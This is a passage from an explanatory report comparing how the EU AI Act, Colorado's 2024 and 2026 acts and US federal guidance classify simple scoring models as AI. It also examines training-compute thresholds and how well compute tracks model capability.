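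These grades suggest that the banks may have gained less than they think. If the steps before a regression count, many scorecards are at Level 2 or 3 under any reading of paragraph 42. Data Protection Report also doubts that the exemption would cover a system that combines regression with other techniques.

Poretschkin argues that a scorecard still gets its structure from data if an expert merges two similar bands, but loses the capability to infer if the expert throws away the computer's cut-offs and writes new ones. A lender could therefore move from a level where the act clearly applies to one where it may not by having its staff redraw the bands by hand and choose the facts themselves. On these figures, that would lower AUC by about 0.0015. Customers would notice almost no difference, and a regulator would need the project files to detect the change.

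### The case for leaving regression out

Paragraph 42 gives a bad argument for its position, and the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) gives a better one. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote the opinion on its own initiative while legislators were considering the Digital Omnibus.

The ECB's main argument is that regression models are transparent. Linear and logistic regressions have a small, stable set of parameters, and standard tools can measure the influence of each. In the bank's scorecard, one more missed payment adds 0.9 to z, which multiplies the odds of default by e^0.9, or about 2.5, for every applicant. Nobody can derive such a simple statement from a neural network's parameters. The ECB sees the high-risk duties as a response to black-box models, and concludes that applying them to regression would add cost without reducing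 risk much, particularly in banks, whose supervisors already examine these models closely.

The exclusion it wants is also better designed. It asks that regression no longer count as high-risk when a lender uses it on its own for credit scoring, and suggests that legislators could write this into Annex III. The fitted scorecard would still be an AI system under such an amendment, so the act's bans would still apply to it. The exclusion would depend on a feature of the finished formula, which anyone can check. The request is narrower than the view that the banks attribute to the ECB's 2021 opinion. According to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), the ECB had said that simple techniques under human supervision were not risky, and the federation listed decision trees among those techniques.

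A transparent model can still be unfair. Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, yet it gave a marginalised group favourable outcomes at only 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. The neural network was worse, at 0.58, which gives some support to the ECB's view that complex models deserve more attention. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by about one point. That is a small loss, but a lender has to measure the disparity before it can fix it, and an exclusion would remove duties to examine data and test for bias. The OECD is more cautious about simple systems, saying that they can still carry risk and need assurance, though the assurance may be easier to provide. On that view, the fitted scorecard should get lighter duties rather than none.

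The appeal to existing supervision is weaker than it looks because prudential supervisors exist to keep banks sound. The ECB notes in the same opinion that they do not share the mandate of the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of it. A model can predict losses accurately and meet banking supervisors' requirements while treating one group of applicants badly.

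### How much the guidelines settle

Regulators have continued to treat the question as open since the guidelines appeared. In November 2025, nine months after the first version, Singh, Schupbach and two colleagues (2025) published a chart in *AI's impact on banking* of the methods that 13 banks use for credit scoring and fraud detection. All four work at the ECB or the Dutch or German central bank. In a note under the chart, they warn that there is "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the act. In its opinion four months later, the ECB pointed to paragraph 42 as a place where the Commission could clarify the matter.

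In May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, the guidelines also cover the definition of an AI system, and the consultation ran until June 23. Like the earlier guidelines, they cannot bind the Court of Justice, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the act are expected to follow them.

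A bank that treats its regression model as exempt can therefore hope that its regulator will agree, but it has no protection if a court does not. Data Protection Report puts the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The act exempts existing systems, so the question becomes pressing when a bank next rebuilds its model. Even so, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test for bias now because retraining takes months, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026).

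Data Protection Report recommends checking first whether a tool's purpose is on the high-risk list, and only then whether the tool is an AI system. For companies that follow this advice, the definition of an AI system may exempt a tool from rules that its use would otherwise trigger, which is more or less how the definition works for everything on the list.

### Simple models in OECD and US federal texts

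The OECD would probably count both scorecards as AI, since it accepts models that people build by hand and says its definition covers simple and complex systems. It still calls a system AI when an engineer supplies the system's knowledge, and it regards the engineer as the source of part of the intelligence. The benefit rules probably qualify too, and the OECD gives decisions about public benefits as an example of a setting that may raise greater concern. This breadth is tolerable in a text that imposes no duties, but a statute that copied the definition and required an audit would cover a great deal of office software.

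President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a definition of "AI model" that looks just as broad. It covered any part of an information system that uses AI technology and turns inputs into outputs with "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". The committee's scorecard is certainly computational, but to be covered it must also use AI technology. That depends on the definition of AI that Congress passed, under which the fitted scorecard probably qualifies and the committee's may not.

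The definition of an AI model outlived the order and reappears in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. For "artificial intelligence", OMB uses a definition from a 2019 defence act and adds notes on how to read it. In one note, OMB writes that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify" because of a lack of technical complexity, whatever its type of model and however few its parameters or little its training data. In another, it excludes systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules" and software that merely repeats an observed practice exactly.

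The memorandum therefore covers simple models but exempts hand-coded rules. If a federal loan programme uses the scorecard with fitted weights as the principal basis for its decisions, the three-number formula is AI, and OMB presumes that the use is "high-impact". The agency must then test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and give applicants a chance to appeal to a person. If a committee set the weights, M-25-21 requires none of that. The benefit rules are also exempt, although decisions on federal benefits are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

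| Text | Fitted scorecard | Committee scorecard | Benefit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) with recital 12 | AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Commission guidelines, banks' reading of paragraph 42 | Not AI | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
| Commission guidelines, ICCL's reading of paragraph 42 | AI | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
| OECD definition and memorandum | AI | Probably AI | Probably AI |
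| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Probably AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| OMB M-25-21 (federal agencies only) | AI | Not AI | Not AI |

OMB's line is much easier to apply than the Commission's. An agency has to find out whether any part of the system's behaviour came from data, but it need not argue about whether its method is basic, old or good enough. It is well placed to find out, since it either built the system or can ask the contractor that did. For the yearly inventory of AI uses, which only requires reporting, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure.

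OMB's line treats the two loan applicants differently because it depends on who chose the numbers in the formula, which is the only difference between their cases. Colorado's 2026 act can treat them the same, since both formulas compute on personal data to help make a decision about a person.

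## Colorado's move from AI systems to decisions

Colorado's 2024 act might well have treated the two scorecards differently, because it applied to AI systems and defined them using the OECD's word "infers". The 2026 act dropped inference from its main definition and applies to software that influences important decisions about people, whether or not the software learned anything. Learning can still matter under the act's exemption for spreadsheets.

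### The 2024 test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Software could be high-risk only if it was an AI system, defined as a "machine-based system" that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". This definition is close to the OECD's 2023 wording but omits autonomy and adaptiveness. The legislators adopted neither the EU's exclusion for rules that people wrote nor the OECD's acceptance of models built by hand.

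The system also had to make a "consequential decision" or be a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, somebody got education, a job, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. The word "substantial" is misleading, because an output such as a score could qualify without changing the result. It only had to assist in the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome".

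Even then, the act excluded systems meant for a "narrow procedural task". It also excluded everyday technologies such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. This proviso made the list almost pointless, since software that played no substantial part in a consequential decision was not high-risk anyway. The list did not exclude a bank that scored loan applicants in a spreadsheet, so whether the act covered the bank depended on whether its spreadsheet could infer.

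### The 2026 test

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement act uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence system". It defines this as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as a prediction, ranking or score, which somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Nothing in this definition concerns models, training or inference, so a company can apply it without knowing how its software was developed.

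The word "inference" remains only in exclusions, where it means a conclusion about a person, so the dispute over whether "infers" refers to running a model or building one does not arise. For example, using software to present information for human review is not a consequential decision if the software produces no score, ranking, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes to define "other inference" as an "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion".

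Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) becomes "covered" when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, such as by scoring people or constraining the choice. On its face, this test is stricter than the one in the 2024 act, which required only that an output could have changed the result.

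Legislators also revised the list of decisions, removing legal services, redefining housing as the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, and adding public benefits to essential government services. The act excludes advertising, routine scheduling, anti-money-laundering controls and activities relating to fraud prevention. On a plain reading, a model that flags a benefit claim as suspicious could delay someone's income without triggering any duty. Under the 2024 act, anti-fraud software lost its exclusion once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

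### Four cases under both acts

The fitted scorecard probably falls under both acts. Its weights came from data, which satisfies most readings of "infers", and the bank uses the score to decide on credit. The 2024 act treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent guidance on high-risk AI, including regular audits for discrimination. The 2026 act has no such clause, but a lender can add the Colorado information to the notice that federal credit law already requires when it refuses credit.

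Under the 2024 act, the dispute over the committee scorecard would have been about whether it "infers" its outputs. A court that followed the EU's recital would have found that the act didn't cover the scorecard, but one that followed the OECD would have found that it did. The 2026 act covers both the committee's formula and the fitted one. If the bank refuses an applicant because either formula scored them at 0.25, they get the same explanation and can ask for the same review.

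The benefit rules raise the same argument under the 2024 act, but the 2026 act is better for the claimant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, contain a very similar example. An organisation that helps people with home-buying closing costs uses software to check eligibility, and an employee reviews the result. The organisation turns down an applicant whose income is above the programme's $75,000 limit. The department treats the software as covered ADMT and expects the organisation to explain the refusal.

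Both acts may exclude public agencies, because they define a deployer as a person "doing business" in Colorado and don't specify whether that includes a government agency. But legislators listed public benefits among the covered decisions, so they presumably expected the law to cover the software used in those decisions.

Both acts cover the fine-tuned screener, which ranks people for jobs. The recruitment firm is a developer under either, although the acts define an "intentional and substantial modification" of somebody else's system differently. The deployer is harder to identify if the firm runs the model itself and sends employers only a list of names. The department acknowledges that the 2026 act does not explicitly deal with this arrangement, and asks in its notice who should be responsible when a staffing agency operates the technology and an employer relies on the output. The August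 draft defines "deploy" as using covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a decision. This suggests that the employer is the deployer, though a firm that decides whom to put forward may be one too.

| Case | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted scorecard | Probably covered, unless the bank qualified as compliant through its regulators | Covered |
| Committee scorecard | Unclear; depends on "infers" | Covered |
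| Benefit rules | Unclear; depends on "infers" | Covered, if the agency counts as "doing business" |
| Fine-tuned screener | Covered | Covered |

### Spreadsheets and machine learning

These results assume that the software is not a spreadsheet. The 2026 act kept a list of everyday technologies but dropped the proviso that had made the old list pointless. It now excludes calculators and databases from the definition of ADMT unconditionally, and it defines neither. An agency might argue that a program comparing an income with a limit is only a calculator, though the closing-costs example suggests that the attorney general would disagree. Spreadsheets are excluded only if a person has to analyse the results and the spreadsheets "do not use machine learning", foundation models or large language models.

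Suppose a loan officer keeps the bank's formula in a spreadsheet, with missed payments in column B and years in the job in column C:

`=1/(1+EXP(-(-2+0.9*B2-0.3*C2)))`

For the applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job, the spreadsheet shows 0.25. If the officer weighs that number against the rest of the file, the spreadsheet arguably requires human analysis. If the bank adds a column that prints "refuse" for anything above 0.20, and the officer simply sends the letter, the spreadsheet doesn't require human analysis and is ADMT, no matter who chose the weights.

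When the officer does analyse the result, the outcome depends on the machine learning condition, and the two scorecards are again treated differently. The spreadsheet is exempt if it uses the committee's weights. If it uses the fitted weights, the bank could argue that the file contains only arithmetic and that any learning happened in another program, before somebody typed in three numbers. But the same is true of almost any finished model. A neural network usually learns nothing while it scores an applicant, and a small one could be built in a spreadsheet. If a court accepted the bank's argument, the words "machine learning" would exclude very little, so a court would more likely look at where the numbers came from.

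The bank's better argument is that logistic regression is statistics rather than machine learning. Neither the act nor the August draft rules define machine learning, and the EU's unresolved argument over regression shows how long people can disagree about this. Machine learning ordinarily means estimating weights from past cases, so the fitted spreadsheet probably fails the condition, though that prediction is uncertain.

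The question matters most to small organisations, which do more of this work in spreadsheets. Colorado's act has no minimum size and covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. A landlord with a dozen flats who ranks applicants on a points sheet is exempt if a person chose the points and the landlord thinks about the result. If the landlord downloaded a template whose author had fitted the points to records of past tenants, the landlord probably loses the exemption, and the cells would not show that the points had been fitted.

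### How much influence is enough

A rule triggered by use avoids questions about where a model's weights came from, but it raises new ones about what happened when somebody made a decision. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and may also clarify the meaning of "materially influence". The law firm Davis Polk describes the act's effective date as depending on those rules being finished on time, but the effective-date clause has no such condition.

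In August the Colorado Department of Law offered two versions of the test for whether an output is too minor to count. Under Standard 1, an output counts unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output counts only if it was a "substantial factor", and it may not be one when independent information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 brings back a phrase from the 2024 act with a stricter meaning.

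Both versions presume material influence when a score or other output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. If the loan officer sees the score of 0.25, reads the applicant's bank statements, and refuses the loan, the presumption applies. Under Standard 1, the bank could rebut it by showing that the officer had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the bank could instead show that the officer had analysed substantial other information that supported the refusal, understood it, and had the authority to decide either way.

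The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of October 6, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business federation, supports that choice but wants the department to remove the presumption based on agreement between score and decision. It argues that the presumption would also catch a careful reviewer who reached the same answer independently. The objection is fair, since agreement doesn't prove that the score caused the decision, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the bank has that evidence. Officers may also not know how much the score swayed them, so a judgment recorded before they see it is much better evidence than their later assurance.

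The presumption also fits awkwardly with the duty to give notice. A deployer must tell people about the technology before using it to influence a decision. At that point, nobody knows whether the decision will agree with the output or how much other information the officer will read. A bank would therefore be sensible to notify everybody, but its duties after a refusal will depend on what each officer did with each file.

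Another request from the Chamber would partly undo the move away from process. In September, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, asked the department to list "deterministic systems implementing predefined human criteria" as technology that generally does not materially influence decisions. In October the Chamber asked for confirmation that "if-then" cut-off tools are not covered ADMT at all, since they "exercise no discretion of their own". A fitted scorecard with fixed weights has no discretion either. The tools in the request differ from it because people set their criteria, so the request is in substance the EU's exclusion for human-defined rules. If the department agreed, the act would no longer cover the benefit rules.

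The interim draft already goes partway in this direction because, by Crenshaw's account, it accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against material influence. An agency could argue that the income limit decided the claim and the software merely applied it. That argument is reasonable when the program works. But when a programming mistake cuts off a claimant, the software has clearly affected the outcome, and that claimant needs the explanation most.

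California's rules on ADMT, which also apply from January 1, 2027, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "substantially replace" human decision-making, so it doesn't matter there either whether the technology learns. The rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules would probably not cover the scorecard, because the loan officer read the bank statements. The trade association CCIA (2026) told Colorado that the state's threshold was significantly lower than California's. Standard 2 narrows that gap considerably, since the evidence it accepts in rebuttal resembles California's test of human involvement.

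### The duties that went and those that stayed

The 2026 act covers kinds of software that the 2024 act did not clearly cover, but it requires less from the people who build and use it. Legislators kept the 2024 act's provisions on notices, correction and human review, with changes, and dropped most of the rest.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Individual notice, with a description of the system and its purpose | Notice, which a prominent public posting can satisfy |
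| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within thirty days, a description of the decision and the technology's role; data types and sources on request |
| Wrong data | Opportunity to correct it | Instructions for correcting it, but not for scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | Appeal, with human review if "technically feasible" | Review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
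| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Assessment | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment, with exceptions for some small deployers | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Discrimination, within ninety days of discovery | None |

A law that covers a wide range of systems is much easier to accept when its duties are light. Telling a claimant that software compared her income with a limit costs an agency little. A yearly impact assessment of that comparison would cost much more and probably find little, since anybody can read the rule. Whether the benefit rules could "infer" would have mattered more under the 2024 act, because its duties were heavier.

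The 2026 act is stricter than the 2024 act on some points. The 2024 act left "human review" undefined, while the 2026 act requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. However, until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing, if the violation can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated.

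Colorado's trigger is the same for a simple formula and a large network, but complying may turn out to be far harder with the network. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer must give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and fails to comply if it cannot explain them accurately. The bank can do this easily with either scorecard, because each missed payment adds 0.9 to z. An employer using the fine-tuned screener would find it much harder. In its September letter, the Chamber objects that the draft would in effect ban systems that nobody can explain case by case, and argues that the act requires only a plain description.

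### Why Colorado changed course

Legislators first set February 1, 2026 as the start date for the 2024 act's main duties, then postponed it to June 30 before replacing the act. Businesses objected mostly to the duties. Davis Polk counts the risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and duty of reasonable care among the act's most controversial elements, and the new act omits them.

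The replacement took a good deal from the governor's working group, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the group's proposed framework would let lenders send one combined notice under federal and state law, let schools rely on their existing student-records procedures, and set a three-year period for keeping records. The 2026 act includes all three provisions.

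xAI sued only five weeks before Governor Polis signed the new act, so the suit probably added urgency more than ideas, though legislators did remove the duty that the federal complaint attacked.

Neither business nor advocacy groups are satisfied. Business groups got rid of the assessments and now object to the definitions, which the Chamber calls broader than those in California, Connecticut or the EU's data protection law. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that they also complained at the October 26 hearing about the short time left to comply. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed for stronger rules.

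PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new act as a shift from the technology to the real-world outcomes it produces. That accurately describes what triggers the act, but it is much less accurate about the act's duties, because legislators removed the requirements to look at outcomes across groups of people. A refused applicant may receive an accurate explanation about her missed payments without learning that the same formula approves people like her at two-thirds the rate of everybody else, as Alcarva's regression did. She could still sue under existing discrimination law if she suspected a disparity. Under the 2024 act, the lender would have had to check for one every year, unless it qualified for an exemption.

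## Triggers based on training compute

Rules based on training compute cover a model because of how much arithmetic went into training it, however it is later used, whereas Colorado's 2026 act covers software regardless of its origin. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

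### Estimating training compute

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate them. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The program first runs the model forward to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four.

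Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on four trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. It gives too high a figure for newer designs that use only part of the network for each token.

The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the length of the run in seconds (L), each chip's theoretical top speed (H) and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice (U). Take 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

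C = N × L × H × U = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This method requires no knowledge of the model, so a data centre's operator could make the estimate from its own records. Its weak point is utilisation, since assuming 30% instead of 40% lowers the estimate for the same run to 4.7 × 10^25.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, which is a wide margin for models near a threshold. The first model's estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 is just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10^25.

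Fitting the bank's scorecard would take only about 10^10 operations, even with an inefficient program that went through 100,000 past loans 3,000 times and did 30 operations per loan each time. A laptop can do that in seconds. The lowest threshold in any of the rules below is ten trillion times higher. The committee scorecard and the benefit rules had no training at all. No compute trigger could cover these three systems, though they determine who gets a loan or an income.

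### The numbers in Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act

President Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these mostly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. The order then told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting, and set numbers to use until it had done so:

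- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training, if its machines are in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A company above the first or second threshold had to report its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

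The cluster threshold equals 100,000 of the chips in the hardware example. The developer with 20,000 chips would not have had to report its cluster, but it would have had to report a model trained there for about 145 days, because the training would have reached 10^26 operations. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Its drafters accepted that the danger in a given amount of compute depends on the training data.

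The AI Act has one compute threshold in the law and another in guidance. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

The lower threshold helps companies tell whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties on documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. The act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, and the Commission decided that no list of tasks could settle whether a model meets it. Its guidelines instead treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

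The consultation draft of April 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts. The Commission says it raised the threshold because several of the smaller models it had first used as examples came from universities and non-profits, for research only, and it decided that they did not represent what the act should cover.

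The new threshold is based on eight unnamed commercial models with very roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute depends only loosely on model size. One model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold while another with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model's developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

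The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. The Commission says a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, while a model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can do many things. A model trained on DNA with 10^24 FLOP would have been over the American threshold for biological models, but it would probably not count as general-purpose under the European guidelines, since it generates neither language nor pictures.

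| Rule | Line | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, mainly biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Same | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Report of location and total computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
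| AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force |
| Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Model probably counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |

State laws on frontier developers in the US also use 10^26, so the number has outlived the order.

### The EU presumption and its rebuttal

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act uses a process trigger, training compute, to help apply a model trigger, which is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The compute threshold determines who has the burden of proof. Above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must show that its model is not among the most advanced. Below that, the Commission has to act if it thinks a model belongs in that group.

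A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before training starts. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits, as in 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It would normally submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and details such as the model's size and training data. The Commission considers whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the total exceeds 10^25. It will not accept the provider's safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the act requires systemic-risk models to have them.

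The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the provider contests its classification. They end only if the Commission accepts the provider's case, and even then the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, without the presumption, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

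Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce this procedure with penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to the Commission, the limit is whichever is higher, and failing to notify is a ground for a fine.

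The Commission interprets "the most advanced models" relative to the current leading models, so the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as those models improve. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today therefore has a better case for rebuttal than the same model would have had in 2024, when fewer models were ahead of it. Providers can use rebuttal to correct for a threshold that has become too low, though they must do the paperwork for each model. Correcting for a threshold that is too high is less automatic, because the Commission must first find out that a model below it is unusually capable.

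### Which operations count

Executive Order 14110 did not define which operations counted as training. Under recital 111 of the EU AI Act, training compute includes the computation used in activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long initial training run on a large body of text, and synthetic data is training material that a model generates.

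The European Commission reads this broadly for the 10^25 line, and counts in principle all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates a hundred practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the work of generating all hundred. The exceptions are for:

- tests that only measure the model;
- experiments that taught the engineers something but whose results they threw away;
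- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- separate "reward" models that grade another model's answers during training;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

For the 10^23 line the Commission counts only the compute that directly adjusts the parameters, so one model can have two totals.

These choices matter near the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has an earlier model of the same size generate 10^12 tokens of practice text, and trains on the best tenth. Generating a token takes only the forward step, about two operations per parameter, so generating the text adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the best tenth adds 2.4 × 10^23. The total rises from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the act. If the developer published all of the practice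 text, it could leave out the compute used to generate it. The total would then be 9.84 × 10^24, just under the threshold, even though the model would be identical.

Such precision is a little absurd given the 30% margin, and a provider this close to the threshold would be sensible to notify anyway. But the example shows that the total depends partly on what is counted. Two developers could run the same calculations on the same chips and report different numbers, depending on where their training text came from.

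### Why lawmakers count operations

One advantage of compute over a capability test is that a developer knows it before training starts. A company that has booked 20,000 chips for 90 days can work out its total before the first day, when there is no model to test. A duty that applies during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, needs a trigger that is known by then.

Training compute is also a simple measure. The Commission points out that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. A small company can find out in an afternoon whether a compute rule affects it, but would need much longer to determine whether its model can do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and a lawyer might still disagree with the result.

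A very large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs a building full of expensive chips, a great deal of electricity, and often another company's cloud service. Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters as well as models, and sought reports from cloud companies, so the government would not have had to rely on the developer alone. The European rules depend more on the provider's own estimate of training compute.

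Compute rules also spare small firms, at least at the higher thresholds. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and the chips and utilisation in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. Few start-ups spend that much on one model. But 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's lower threshold, costs only about $140,000, which a modest company or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The draft's threshold of 10^22 would have cost about $14,000 to reach. The lower threshold hardly works as an exemption for small firms, which is one reason its duties need to be light.

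### How well compute tracks capability

These advantages depend on compute being some indication of how dangerous a model is. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, while Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for thresholds to work. They had to argue largely from forecasts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports much of Hooker's worry, though compute is still of some use.

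Much of the case for compute triggers comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. For a given method, more compute lowers the loss fairly predictably, which is why people expected compute to predict capability.

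*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog post about the company's figures, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning models.

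On the Commission's broad reading, the compute counted toward the EU's 10^25 threshold includes reinforcement learning, but the threshold may still reflect the gain from it poorly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed that the reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 used nearly as much compute as its pretraining. If that guess is right, reinforcement learning less than doubled the total, while the main European and American thresholds are ten times apart. An increase of that size would push a model over a threshold only if it was already close.

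Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks like these. If so, progress depended on what developers trained their models to do as well as how much they trained them, and a count of operations measures only the amount of training.

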